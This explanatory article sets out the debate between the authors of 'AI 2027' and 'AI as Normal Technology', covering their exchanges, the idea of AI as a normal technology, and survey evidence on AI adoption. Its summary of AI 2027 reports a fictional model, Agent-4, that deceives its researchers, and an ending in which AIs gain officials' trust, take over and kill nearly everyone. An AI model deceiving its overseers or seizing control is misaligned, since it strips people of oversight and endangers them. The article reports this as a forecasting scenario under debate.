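# The debate between the authors of AI as Normal Technology and the authors of AI 2027

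## The two documents, their authors and the record of their exchanges

In April 2025 two teams published opposing accounts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the world. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues dated 3 April, describes month by month how AI overtakes human researchers during 2027 and soon afterwards remakes or ends human civilisation. On 15 April Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. The two teams have argued ever since, in podcasts, in blog posts and at a workshop. In November 2025 five of the seven authors signed a joint statement of what they agree on.

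### The vocabulary of the dispute

Both sides use the same handful of terms, sometimes with different things in mind.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. In the joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) compare benchmarks to exams and AI systems to the students taking them. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as ordering a meal on a website or changing a program's code, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.

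AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled meaning, which has caused much confusion. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, a November 2024 Undark podcast episode, Kokotajlo and Narayanan both took it to mean AI that can do every economically valuable task. In their joint statement, the authors used "strong AGI" to mean AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and cheaper. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though Kokotajlo has at times required only that it be slightly better than the best humans at every task that matters.

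Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. Scott Alexander, one of the AI 2027 authors, explained in an older post, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, how AI could speed up its own development. An AI that does 1% of the work of building the next AI speeds up development a little, and one that does half of the work speeds it up more. An AGI could by definition do all of the work, faster than people and in millions of copies, and each generation of AI would then speed up the development of the next.

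Diffusion is the process by which people and organisations adopt a technology and change their work around it. It is slower than deployment, which only means putting a capability into a product people can use. A company can deploy a chatbot to every phone in a day, but a hospital may need years to rebuild its routines around one.

Alignment means training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. Control means limiting, monitoring and auditing a system to try to keep it safe even if its alignment has failed.

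### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. He left the company in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AGI approached, and he now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's future. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the years to 2026, and people took the new one seriously partly because of the earlier one's record. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting tournament, and has researched the robustness of AI systems. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, after doing safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean was finishing a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Harvard. Alexander, a doctor and well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite the team's material in a livelier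 style.

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and wrote it again the same way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. They also concede that it depicts one of many possible futures. Their single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that they had tried to be as detailed as they could while staying plausible, and to avoid a story with too few strange events. He suspects they still included too few.

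The story opens in mid-2025 with agents that bungle everyday errands, while specialised coding and research agents begin to change those professions out of public view. By late 2025 OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for the real leaders, is building the largest data centres in the world, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain then turns its models on AI research itself. Kokotajlo summarised the plot in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025): AI first automates coding, the faster research produces AI that can run the whole research process, and that AI produces superintelligence. All of this happens inside the company during 2027, while the economy outside looks much as it did in 2025. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and the two governments slide into an arms race. Researchers then find signs that the company's newest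 model, Agent-4, is misaligned and has been deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee of officials and executives in charge keeps using the model for fear of losing to China. Its successors gain the trust of the government and the military, the economy transforms rapidly from 2028, and by 2030 the AIs have taken over and killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee withdraws Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity gains great wealth and a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, but a very small group of people controls it.

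The team wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there when the essay came out. They had already written *AI Snake Oil*, a book and newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI products, so many readers knew them as debunkers. They wrote the essay for a different purpose, which they say was to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition. They also say that they describe what they see as the median outcome, though they give no probabilities.

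In Part I, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and adoption. They argue that each moves at its own pace, so transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. In Part II they describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, in which people and organisations keep control and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. They leave out superintelligence because they consider the idea, as usually conceived, incoherent. In Part III they discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and consider which protections make sense against each if AI is a tool rather than something like a humanlike mind. In Part IV, on policy, they want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and adapt to unexpected developments. They warn that drastic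 measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, since its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

"AI as Normal Technology" does not try to look beyond the world described in its Part II. It compares the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it was useful to think about an industrial society but nobody could have predicted electricity or computers.

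### Why readers took them as a pair

The two documents appeared twelve days apart by coincidence, and neither team wrote in reply to the other. Both drew far larger audiences than their authors had expected. About a million people visited the AI 2027 page in its first few weeks, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Narayanan and Kapoor have said their essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done.

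People soon began treating the two documents as a pair. Within three weeks of the essay's publication, a Washington advocacy group held a debate between authors from both teams. On 3 June 2025, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* discussed the documents together for a general British readership. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, noted that the two papers had caused much debate and that the columnist Ezra Klein had used them to represent differing views of AI. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander wrote that circumstances had made the teams foils, one seen as the people who think AI will be fast and the other as the people who think it will be slow. He thought this was not quite right but "pretty close".

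The two documents are hard to compare because AI 2027 is a story with dates, while AI as Normal Technology is a framework without them. In June 2025, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to describe his own alternative to AI 2027 and say where it would begin to diverge. Narayanan found this hard. He said any single scenario would be one sample from a very broad range of possible futures, though he did sketch how the software industry might change over a couple of decades. Much of the later discussion was about finding questions specific enough for both sides to answer.

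### The exchanges, in order

- 11 November 2024: Kokotajlo and Narayanan on *Entanglements*, a podcast of the science magazine Undark, five months before either document existed. Brooke Borel, who hosts the show with Anna Rothschild, interviewed the two men separately about whether AI might kill everyone and then brought them together. The show's purpose is to look for common ground between experts who disagree.

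- 6 May 2025: Lifland and Kapoor in a live online debate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, hosted it, and its staff member McKenna Fitzgerald moderated. As MacKenzie, in *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*, announced it, the question was whether a sharp turn towards superhuman systems is imminent, or whether treating AI as humanlike distorts public understanding and policy.

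- By 24 May 2025: Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan in the tenth issue of Asterisk, a magazine of long essays. Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, is not one of the AI 2027 authors, but she shares their worry that AI could advance very fast inside companies before outsiders notice. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in print, spend much of their time asking what observations would tell their two views apart.

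- 4 June 2025: Kokotajlo and Narayanan on *Limitless*, a podcast from the makers of the cryptocurrency show Bankless. The hosts had prepared seven topics for a discussion of about 70 minutes, but the guests soon began to question each other directly. Of the spoken debates, this one gives the fullest side-by-side account of the two positions.

- By summer 2025: Kokotajlo and Kapoor. Alexander links to this debate in his rebuttal, which is the best evidence for when it took place.

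- July 2025: a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini took part. The participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, failed.

- July or August 2025: Alexander's rebuttal, on the AI Futures Project's blog. He says that the team started writing two days after the Grok chatbot declared itself "MechaHitler", an episode of early July. The post supplements the spoken debates with a written reply to the Knight Institute essay, against six of its theses.

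- 9 September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate their thesis in a shorter form, try to clear up common misreadings and compare their view with AI 2027. They also renamed their newsletter after the essay and announced a book for 2027.

- 12 November 2025: the joint statement, on Asterisk's blog. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed it; Alexander and Dean did not. It grew out of the July workshop and other conversations. Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. It sets out eleven points of agreement, with the aim of making the remaining differences easier to understand and of showing policymakers what makes sense under either view.

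- June 2026: Hard Fork Live, the stage event of the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork*, where the debate continued before an audience.

The two teams do not seem to have debated each other in public since then, though both have kept arguing their case with other people. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate on AI. Pinker declined in an open letter, and Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In late November Kokotajlo met Ege Erdil, a researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely before 2029. Patel (2026), who hosted them in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he had thought. The AI Futures Project has also published AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China become highly transparent about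 their AI research. The team wrote it to test a policy proposal by working through in detail how the proposal might play out. Kokotajlo defended the scenario on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are founding a nonprofit with Rishi Bommasani called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. The three announced it on 10 November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They say that adapting to advanced AI will require evidence on the prospects for AI that improves itself, the pace of AI's diffusion, and what holds back its effects.

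## What "normal technology" claims, and whether a middle position exists

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is three claims. They describe today's AI as a tool that people control. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, while its effects build up over decades. They also say that people should treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which they think takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

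A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another. The AI 2027 authors agree with the description. In the joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues all call AI a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, although the AI 2027 authors add in a note that it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the prediction. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel addresses only one part of that prediction in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), where he finds that people are adopting generative AI in a way so ordinary that it is "boring even". A reader can also accept the prescription alone, since someone who expects companies to hand AI far too much power has more reason than most to want people to stay in control.

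The prediction, however, depends partly on the prescription. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, pointed this out in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft. He observed that AI 2027 is purely a forecast, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change partly because of choices they think society can and should make. They accept this in their September 2025 guide, calling their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" because people and institutions could bring about very different futures, including the one in AI 2027. This makes the view harder to test. If companies took humans out of the loop and disaster followed, the prediction would have failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that nobody had taken their advice.

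The word "normal" has also misled readers. Narayanan and Kapoor say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they added "normal" to distance themselves from people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology. They do not mean that AI is dull or that its effects are predictable. Cars and social media changed society in ways that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people develop in long conversations with chatbots. Even if capabilities stopped improving today, Narayanan and Kapoor would not try to predict AI's social effects three to five years from now.

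### The argument as the guide restates it

AI as Normal Technology's central claim is that a long causal chain separates an advance in AI from any effect on society. Narayanan and Kapoor divide this chain into four steps. A company first develops a capable model, then has to turn it into a useful product. Users then have to learn what the product is good for and when to distrust it. Finally, organisations may have to change their structure, or legislatures their laws, which often requires many parties to act together.

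Their examples show how much the later steps differ from the early ones. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on personalised recommendations for pesticide use. A better model would not remove the need for that work. The last step is the least predictable. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious.

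Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this chain that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. Companies, regulators and users therefore have many points at which to intervene, and the speed of technical progress matters less than most people in the field think. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A medical AI that made itself ten times more capable would still need a regulator's approval and a hospital willing to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor add in a parenthesis that the limits *should* lie outside the system, so here too they are making a recommendation as well as a prediction.

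The obvious objection to this argument concerns deployment. In AI 2027, the most important user of a model is the company that built it. Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, says adoption by AI companies, the government and the military drives the scenario. He argues that the companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so little stops them from using a new model in their own research the day it is ready.

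Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of this. In the joint statement, they agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, mainly because secrecy would prevent oversight. They still doubt that this will happen. But if it would be dangerous, governments need to know what happens inside the companies before they release any product, and the advice to worry less about development needs at least that exception.

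### What would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their claim as very weak, and say that many people who share their causal picture find it almost tautological. They state it anyway because the opposing worldview seems just as self-evident to the people who hold it. But if the claim is nearly true by definition, readers can fairly ask what evidence would show it to be false.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide is clearest about what could not count as evidence for or against their thesis. Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. They found this strange, because they had never argued that capabilities would stop improving, only that effects would come slowly even if capabilities kept rising fast. A disappointing model therefore did not support their thesis, and a new breakthrough should not count against it.

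This is reasonable for any one model, but it cannot hold for capability in general. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That is a prediction about capability, and every job in which AI overtakes people weakens it. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on this prediction. If AI can do everything a person can do, only better, it is almost tautological that no jobs will be left, and if it can't, that some will. theahura sees no reason to expect a stopping point, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and use the recordings in the next round of training. Newman reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, and also advises readers to watch how fast capabilities grow, which is evidence that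 Narayanan and Kapoor discount.

The authors have named two things that would count heavily against their view, one of which is strong AGI. If it is developed and deployed within a decade of the joint statement, by about late 2035, that will mean the normal technology view has "failed and/or is no longer useful". A more gradual route to strong AGI might leave the framework intact. They expect the gradual route because they regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, which no company could produce in the laboratory alone. They have also argued that people might not recognise AGI even after it had been built, so there could be a long dispute over whether the condition had been met. However, the joint statement defines strong AGI so demandingly that a widely used system that met the definition would be hard to overlook.

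The other is recursive self-improvement, on which their position, or at least its emphasis, has shifted. The main text of the guide presents the causal chain as sound even if AI improves itself. They concede only in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds. Ten months later, Narayanan stated the condition as part of the thesis in a keynote to one of the field's largest research conferences. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He also said that people should take self-improvement seriously, but he still relied on the external limits, maintaining that no milestone reached in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

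Neither test is much help to a policymaker who has to make a decision this year. Because the thesis is about the delay between what AI can do and what it changes, a better test would measure that delay. Narayanan and Kapoor want to turn their project HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system that reports when AI agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think reaching such a threshold is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, and they admit that crossing it would put far more strain on their claims about barriers outside the technology. For example, if agents passed the threshold in law and legal work looked entirely different two years later, that would be strong evidence against the thesis, whether or not anyone had built AGI. It would be strong evidence for the thesis if lawyers still worked much as before after ten years.

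### Why they say the two views cannot be averaged

Many readers have looked for a position halfway between the two documents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say one is surprisingly hard to find. Each document rests on its own account of how technology causes change, so a reader who combines parts of both may end up with contradictory beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They also dispute that their view is extreme. For example, they think their expectations for AI's effect on jobs are towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. They say they could be taken for sceptics only in Silicon Valley, and a reader looking for a moderate position may find that theirs already is one.

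They have a point about blending the two theories. Either outside bottlenecks continue to hold AI back after it has automated AI research, or they don't, and a forecast halfway between the two follows from neither theory. But a reader can be unsure which theory is right without blending them. Someone who gives the AI 2027 account a one-in-four chance is being consistent, and has good reason to prepare for both outcomes.

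The guide also leaves room for at least one middle position. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it this way doesn't look especially hard. They say a reader can coherently accept one without the other, and they report that the economic argument has been better received, particularly among people in charge of AI strategy in various industries. Someone who accepts only the economic argument expects AI to spread slowly through the economy but still worries that people will lose control of it.

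Alexander agrees that the disagreement runs deep and calls it "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer his rebuttal point by point because they thought he had mostly talked past them and that they would only do the same to him. They offered moderated conversations instead, and had done eight to ten of these in the preceding year.

One of their examples is persuasive. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that human abilities come from evolution on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting score. They meant something else by human ability: what people can do with their training and tools, AI among them. For them, the steady improvement of human forecasters that Alexander cited is part of the thesis, and he had offered it as a refutation. (His underlying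 question, why the ceiling should lie so near to what people can do now, survives the clarification.)

Their other main example is less convincing, because here the two sides understand each other and disagree. Alexander called self-improvement the key point of disagreement and was surprised to find it "something of a sideshow" in the essay. They reply that they gave it little space because better technical design cannot remove external bottlenecks. But he had addressed those bottlenecks directly. He argued, perhaps wrongly, that the companies face few of them in their own research and that a superintelligence could help clear the rest, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

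### Other ways to divide the question

In October 2026, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* still introduced Narayanan by presenting a choice between an "alien mind" and something more normal. Several writers have tried to narrow that choice or reject it.

Newman worked through the assumptions behind the essay, among them that today's capabilities are less useful than they look, that each round of progress can't happen until the last has reached real users, and that AI will need human supervision indefinitely. He concluded that most of this comes down to "one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI that is general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people in the loop and pay for other safety measures, even when capable AI makes it tempting not to. His version is more useful than a halfway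 point because it separates what people can only observe from what they can decide. It also shows that the choice will get harder as AI becomes more capable.

Zuckerman, the internet scholar who wrote the article in Prospect, is deeply sympathetic to the argument and objects mainly to the word "normal". For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The most likely cause seemed to be a clumsy hidden instruction, but nobody outside the company could be sure. In Zuckerman's more than 40 years of programming, the errors were his own and the machine was strictly logical. He sees nothing normal in software that its makers struggle to understand. Narayanan and Kapoor's later remarks about unpredictability don't fully answer this objection, because they concern AI's effects on society rather than the behaviour of the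 machine. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, also objects to the word, arguing that a world in which AI automates large parts of most occupations, as Narayanan himself expects, would be highly abnormal.

Farrell thinks the debate is about the wrong things. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* he reduces it to "speed and shoggoths", meaning how soon AI will have wide effects and whether it will have dangerous aims of its own. (Shoggoths are rebellious servant-monsters in an H. P. Lovecraft story, and engineers borrowed the name for language models.) He proposes studying AI as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, and insists that this is a separate position, not a compromise between the other two. He argues that technologies spread slowly in large part because people fight over who will benefit. In his view, Narayanan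 and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about those fights.

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi set out the idea more fully in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They argue that markets, bureaucracies and language models all reduce a complicated world to a manageable summary, and that what the summary omits can make some people richer and others poorer. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades. This made trade easier, but it also let grain elevator owners mix in poor grain until a batch barely qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. A language model that summarizes thousands of public comments on a proposed rule could do similar harm. It would capture the common themes well but could easily miss a comment that told officials something new.

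These questions matter under either side's forecast, because both teams expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Farrell and Shalizi complain that the quarrel over timelines, which they see the joint statement as part of, keeps drawing attention away from these questions. But they offer no opinion on whether or when strong AGI will come, so they give little help to a government that has to prepare for it.

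Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of educational technology, goes furthest. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk she gave on 23 November, she rejects both the predictions of doom and the claim that AI is normal. She argues that calling AI normal presents it as the next step in a story of inevitable progress and hides the corporate and military interests that steer technology. She draws on the historian David Noble, who made that case about factory automation in post-war America. She also asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's book, which called some AI "snake oil", and their essay, and suggests that people may have grown used to the deception.

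Watters concedes that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is ungenerous on the question of inevitability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own course and stress how much people can shape it. But they are mostly interested in choices about how to adopt AI well. They write in their guide that AI is not going away and will not shrink, as cryptocurrency did, to a niche that most people can ignore. Watters was speaking in a series on AI in education, where a teacher or a school may first want to decide whether to use AI at all.

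## How fast AI spreads once it exists

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Their evidence includes the statistical predictions that courts, insurers and child protection agencies were making about people long before chatbots existed. They cite an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. Most of these systems used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in these fields trails invention by decades.

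Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work such as medicine, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave outside tests. Their main example is Epic's tool for warning doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In the test data, the model could therefore detect cases that doctors had already spotted, but a useful warning has to come before the prescription, when that clue is missing. Regulation slows adoption further, since the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. Narayanan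 and Kapoor predict that slow adoption will remain the norm in such work.

AI as Normal Technology expects that elsewhere AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. It draws on the economic historian Paul David's account of the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from the new motors until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

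### The most aggressive adopters

Alexander replies on the AI Futures Project blog that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine the speed. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the software and send its doctors to training sessions. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing. Alexander says that he and a growing number of his fellow doctors do this regularly. He considers it a deeper use of AI than a sepsis score, and it has mostly bypassed the hospitals. He thinks general chatbots spread this way because they are similar enough to people to fit into existing work, so that people can consult them much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. He regards the systems on the list of 50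 as outdated technology from the 2010s.

He also doubts that fear of errors deters people from using AI. After the Grok chatbot's "MechaHitler" episode, its owner withdrew it briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it returned. His other example is the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. Press reports suggested that officials might have taken the formula from a chatbot, since four popular models recommended the same one. The government denied it, so the case proves little, but it points to a gap in the essay's argument, because rules for medical devices don't stop an official from consulting a chatbot.

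Alexander also argues that most people's habits don't matter much to AI 2027, because its scenario depends on adoption by the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. He concedes that factories face more barriers and that some institutions will resist AI for as long as they can, but he doesn't think the slow adopters will decide anything important.

### Where his figures come from

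Alexander supports the first half of the argument with survey results. He writes that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, that 62% of programmers used AI to help with coding, and that 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. He adds that "all of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be."

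The figure for doctors is the weakest. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) describes what appears to be the original poll. Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, and Sermo, a social network for doctors, surveyed a little over 100 physicians, and only those who already used general-purpose language models were eligible. So 76% is the share of existing users who consulted a chatbot on clinical decisions, and the poll did not measure how many doctors were users. In Verasight's *Physicians Survey* of 840 physicians in 2025, only 21% used AI to support clinical decisions, and 54% did not use it in their practice at all.

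The figure for lawyers comes from Clio, which sells software to law firms. Alexander's wording matches the headline of LawNext's *AI adoption by legal professionals jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024). The 79% had adopted AI "to some extent". According to Law360's *Most Legal Professionals Say They Have Adopted Some AI*, 8% of those adopters called their use universal and 34% called it minimal, or about 6% and 27% of everyone surveyed.

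Alexander takes his figure for programmers from a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site about coding. The survey also counts users without measuring how much they use AI. For evidence of how much they use it, he relies on companies' claims about themselves, such as the Microsoft chief executive's claim that AI writes 30% of the company's code.

The 51% matches a survey by the consulting firm Ernst & Young, but Alexander's description of it is too broad. EY (2024) surveyed 445 people in June 2024, all senior federal staff or state and local officials with management duties. A Gallup poll of public-sector staff in general, which Smart Cities Dive covered in March 2026, found that 21% used AI that often. But senior officials may be the right people to ask if the argument is about who makes decisions.

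So three of the four figures overstate how far AI had spread, and the fourth leaves out how much programmers used it. His remark about the trend has proved more accurate. Gallup's 21%, for example, was up from 10% in 2023.

### Deployment and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide that people who argue that AI adoption is rapid usually confuse deployment with diffusion. How far a capability has spread depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They give three examples, some stronger than others.

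The first concerns "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to the guide, less than 1% of users used one on any given day almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them. The number seems to come from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose words the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Altman gave that figure for free users only. Among Plus subscribers it was 7%. Within days of the release of GPT-5, which chose a model automatically, the shares rose to 7% and 24%. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that this shows how much adoption depends on product design. But it also shows that one update could largely remove a barrier that had lasted most of a year, which is closer to Alexander's picture than to the electrification of factories.

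The second example is medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most tasks are mundane even in a high-risk profession, so a doctor who "uses AI" may only be using it to transcribe dictated notes. They say that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The American Medical Association's survey report (AMA, 2025) lists these numbers under "assistive diagnosis", which could cover other software as well as chatbots.

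They are also out of date. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 17% of physicians used AI for assistive diagnosis, and the share using it to summarise research and standards of care had risen from 13% to 39%. The share using AI for at least one purpose in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. The association's headline figure of 81% is higher because it includes physicians who weren't certain which tools their practice offered. Doctors have taken up AI quickly for reading and paperwork and more slowly for diagnosis, roughly as the essay would predict, though diagnostic use still rose five points in little more than a year.

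Later evidence from medicine also counts against Alexander's claim about general chatbots. Ruprecht's CNN report, *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, found that many doctors prefer chatbots built for medicine and don't think ChatGPT is accurate or current enough. The maker of OpenEvidence, one of these medical chatbots, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). As Narayanan and Kapoor say, someone did have to turn the model into a specialised product first, but if that estimate is roughly right, doctors then adopted it very fast.

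Their third example is a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. They object that Instagram was of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription. They also argue that two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work, and that growth slowed once curious people had tried ChatGPT, which apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Growth later picked up, and OpenAI said on 31 July 2026 that its models had more than a billion active users, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026). That count may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones, and it still measures reach, so the objection about work habits stands.

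Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels different from earlier technologies, and they no longer think a cognitive bias is the main reason. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell and websites multiplied. Each new AI capability reaches users as soon as it is released, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster.

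### From 40% of adults to under 1% of output

The statistics in *AI as Normal Technology* are about how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. They note that this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and a rise of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points in labour productivity.

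Among adults aged 18 to 64, 39.4% used generative AI for some purpose. At work, 28% of employed people used it, including 10.6% who used it daily. Based on how often and how long workers used it, the three economists estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all the hours Americans worked. They assumed that AI makes workers 25% more productive during assisted hours, the median result of five randomised studies. A 25% gain in those hours is equivalent to adding 0.125% to 0.875% to the total hours worked.

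The 25% is a gain in output per hour. It equals a 20% time saving, since a worker who produces 1.25 times as much finishes an hour's work in 48 minutes. The figure is also an assumption, and Bick and colleagues warned that results from small studies might not hold for the whole economy. In a later version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, workers' own estimates of the time they saved came to 1.4% of all work hours, well above the top of the range in the essay.

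The survey also bears on whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. About 40% of adults used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas the internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC cost far more and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. A better reason for doubt is the survey's finding that people took up AI faster than the PC at home but at about the same rate at work.

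Alexander doesn't think hours of use are the right measure, because a single session with a chatbot would have been enough to set a country's tariffs. But he also predicts that hours will rise quickly, and says it doesn't matter if they rise only because AI is cheap.

### What the figures show in 2026

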